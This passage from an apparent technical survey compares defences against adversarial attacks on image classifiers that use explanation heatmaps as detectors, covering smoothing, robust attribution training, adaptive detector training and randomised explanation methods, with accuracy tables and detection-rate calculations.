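The largest second derivative of softplus is β/4, so if $w$ has length 1 and the image moves by 0.05, the heatmap can change by at most 1.25 when β is 100 and at most 0.125 when β is 10.

Smoothing can take little extra work if the defender uses the softplus network only to compute heatmaps. Rieger and Hansen object that the heatmap then explains a different network from the one making the decision. Smoothing also helps the attacker. ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, but softplus's is not, so a joint attack can follow the gradient of the defender's own heatmap instead of that of a substitute.

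Robust attribution training adds a stability requirement to the classifier's training. One early version penalises large gradients, and another penalises differences between the integrated-gradients heatmaps of the original and attacked images. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, use Grad-CAM instead. In each training step they make an attacked image $x'$ with PGD and add the penalty

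$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2$$

The first term measures the difference between the classifier's two sets of probabilities, and the second compares the two heatmaps. Other terms train the classifier to rely on meaningful parts of the image because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a stable heatmap can still highlight the wrong region. They report better accuracy on clean and attacked images than rival training methods achieve, though training takes 16% longer.

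This training could make a heatmap detector less effective. If PGD still fools the classifier on some image, the second term trains the classifier to give that image the same heatmap as before the attack. A detector that ignores the predicted class would then miss the attack, even though the attacker did not try to control the heatmap. Chen and colleagues were not designing a detector, so they had no reason to avoid this.

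Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi combine adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels, with a different kind of smoothing. After an early layer, they insert a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps, mixes the blurred channels, and adds the result back to the original maps. ImageNette in the table is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Accuracy, clean / under PGD | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and smoothing |
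|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% / 9.5% | 79.9% / 67.7% | 80.3% / 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% / 4.8% | 80.5% / 54.3% | 80.8% / 53.9% |
| ImageNette | 96.3% / 1.6% | 70.8% / 12.2% | 66.6% / 13.5% |

The classifiers became much harder to fool on the first two datasets, but their clean accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. On ImageNette, clean accuracy fell by 30 points and the classifier gained little robustness. Training on CIFAR-10 used 40 PGD steps per batch, so it needed roughly 40 times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

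Adversarial training made the heatmaps more stable under random noise, and smoothing made them more stable still. But adversarial training also raised relative output stability, which measures how much the heatmap changes relative to the classifier's logits, for both explanation methods on all three datasets. Despite the measure's name, higher values are worse. Smoothing lowered the values, though in the main results never quite to the level of the ordinary classifier.

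Once the label is wrong, a joint attacker wants to change the heatmap without disturbing the prediction. This may be easier on a classifier with a higher value. That remains speculative, because Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi measured the value with small changes to correctly classified images and did not test a joint attack or a detector.

### Why stability can help or hurt detection

A detector needs attacked heatmaps to differ from clean ones by more than clean heatmaps differ among themselves. Training for stability can reduce both differences. Suppose, as in the earlier numerical example, that suspicion scores are normally distributed and the defender accepts 1% false positives:

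| Effect of the training | Spread of scores | Average shift caused by an ordinary attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| Halves both | 0.5 | 2 | 95% |
| Mainly reduces the spread | 0.5 | 3 | 99.99% |
| Mainly reduces the shift | 0.5 | 1 | 37% |

Detection depends only on the ratio of the heatmap's shift under attack to its spread under harmless noise. Stability under harmless noise can therefore prevent false alarms, but stability under attack removes the signal that the detector relies on. AID tries to increase the shift and robust attribution training tries to reduce it, so the two would counteract each other if combined.

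The effect of a stable heatmap on a joint attacker also depends on the detector. If the detector ignores the predicted class, a stable heatmap helps the attacker because it stays close to the original image's heatmap. Against a per-class detector such as ExAD's, the attacker may need to turn a heatmap typical of a bag into one typical of a shirt. A stable heatmap makes this harder because it changes less within the perturbation budget.

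PASA would need new thresholds after such training. On CIFAR-10 it flags unusually stable images, so it might detect little if the classifier were stable on every image.

### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

A defender can also leave the heatmap unchanged and train the detector on images made to fool it. The best recent results come from Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who trained their verifier this way, although the verifier does not use heatmaps.

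In the paper's ablation tests on CIFAR-10, the verifier with adaptive training had an AUC of 0.82 against PGD attacks aimed at it and accepted 54% of them. Without adaptive training, the rest of the design gave almost no protection. The AUC fell to 0.01, and the verifier accepted 99.8% of the attacks.

Making the training attacks more elaborate did not help. Vashagh and Razavi-Far identified up to 256 internal activations per class that best separated genuine images from attacks targeting that class, then made the training attacks imitate the genuine pattern. Across three runs, the verifier had an AUC of 0.79 with this addition and 0.83 without it, although it classified clean images better with the addition.

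The classifier's predictions don't change, but the system rejects about 5% of clean images. It runs two networks instead of one and takes 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds per image. Vashagh and Razavi-Far published it in November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to attack it.

The same training should work for heatmap detectors, but it would take more computation. Vardhan and colleagues needed about 50 seconds and 1,500 steps for each attack on guided backpropagation. At that speed, attacking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once would take 29 days on one graphics card, and the defender would need to repeat the attacks as the detector changed. Using seven steps per image, as the verifier does, would take a little over three hours, but the detector would then learn from much weaker attacks than the ones it might face.

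### Secret and random choices

Producing five heatmaps for every image takes a lot of computation, so a defender might use one method and keep the choice secret, or pick a method at random each time. Rieger and Hansen tested the secret choice by attacking guided backpropagation and computing the heatmap with LRP. On most of the 100 photographs, the LRP heatmap moved less towards the target than the guided-backpropagation heatmap did.

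ExAD's results are less encouraging, since an attack on LRP fooled the guided-backpropagation detector more than 80% of the time. The two studies used different datasets and attacked the two methods in opposite directions. The other study measured how close heatmaps came to their target, while ExAD measured whether they passed a detector, which a heatmap can do even when it is some way from its target. ExAD's test is therefore more relevant to detection, and it suggests that secretly choosing between two related methods adds little protection.

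Choosing one explanation method at random is also weaker than using all of them. When Vardhan and colleagues attacked gradient times input on MNIST, the integrated-gradients detector caught 57% of the images, and each of the three detectors in the other family caught over 89%. Even if the targeted detector caught nothing, a detector picked at random would have caught at least 64% on average. All five together caught 100%.

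Choosing a detector at random also lets an attacker succeed by resubmitting the same image. If the image passes only one of five detectors and the system draws a new one for each submission, four submissions give the attacker a 59% chance of being accepted at least once. The defender could use a secret key to assign each image a fixed detector, but the attacker could change a pixel slightly to get another draw. An attacker who knows the list of methods can also average the gradient over all of them, as Athalye and colleagues did against other random defences. This amounts to attacking the whole ensemble, so random selection saves the defender computing time, but the ensemble must still be able to withstand such an attack.

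Randomness can also come from the classifier. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains classifiers that take a vote over many random subsets of the input, and its explanations have a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Its tests used text. On attacked film reviews, deleting the 10% of words it ranked most important changed the label 98% of the time, so it was good at finding the words behind the wrong prediction. To turn this into a detector, a defender would also need to know how often the same deletion changes the label of a clean review.
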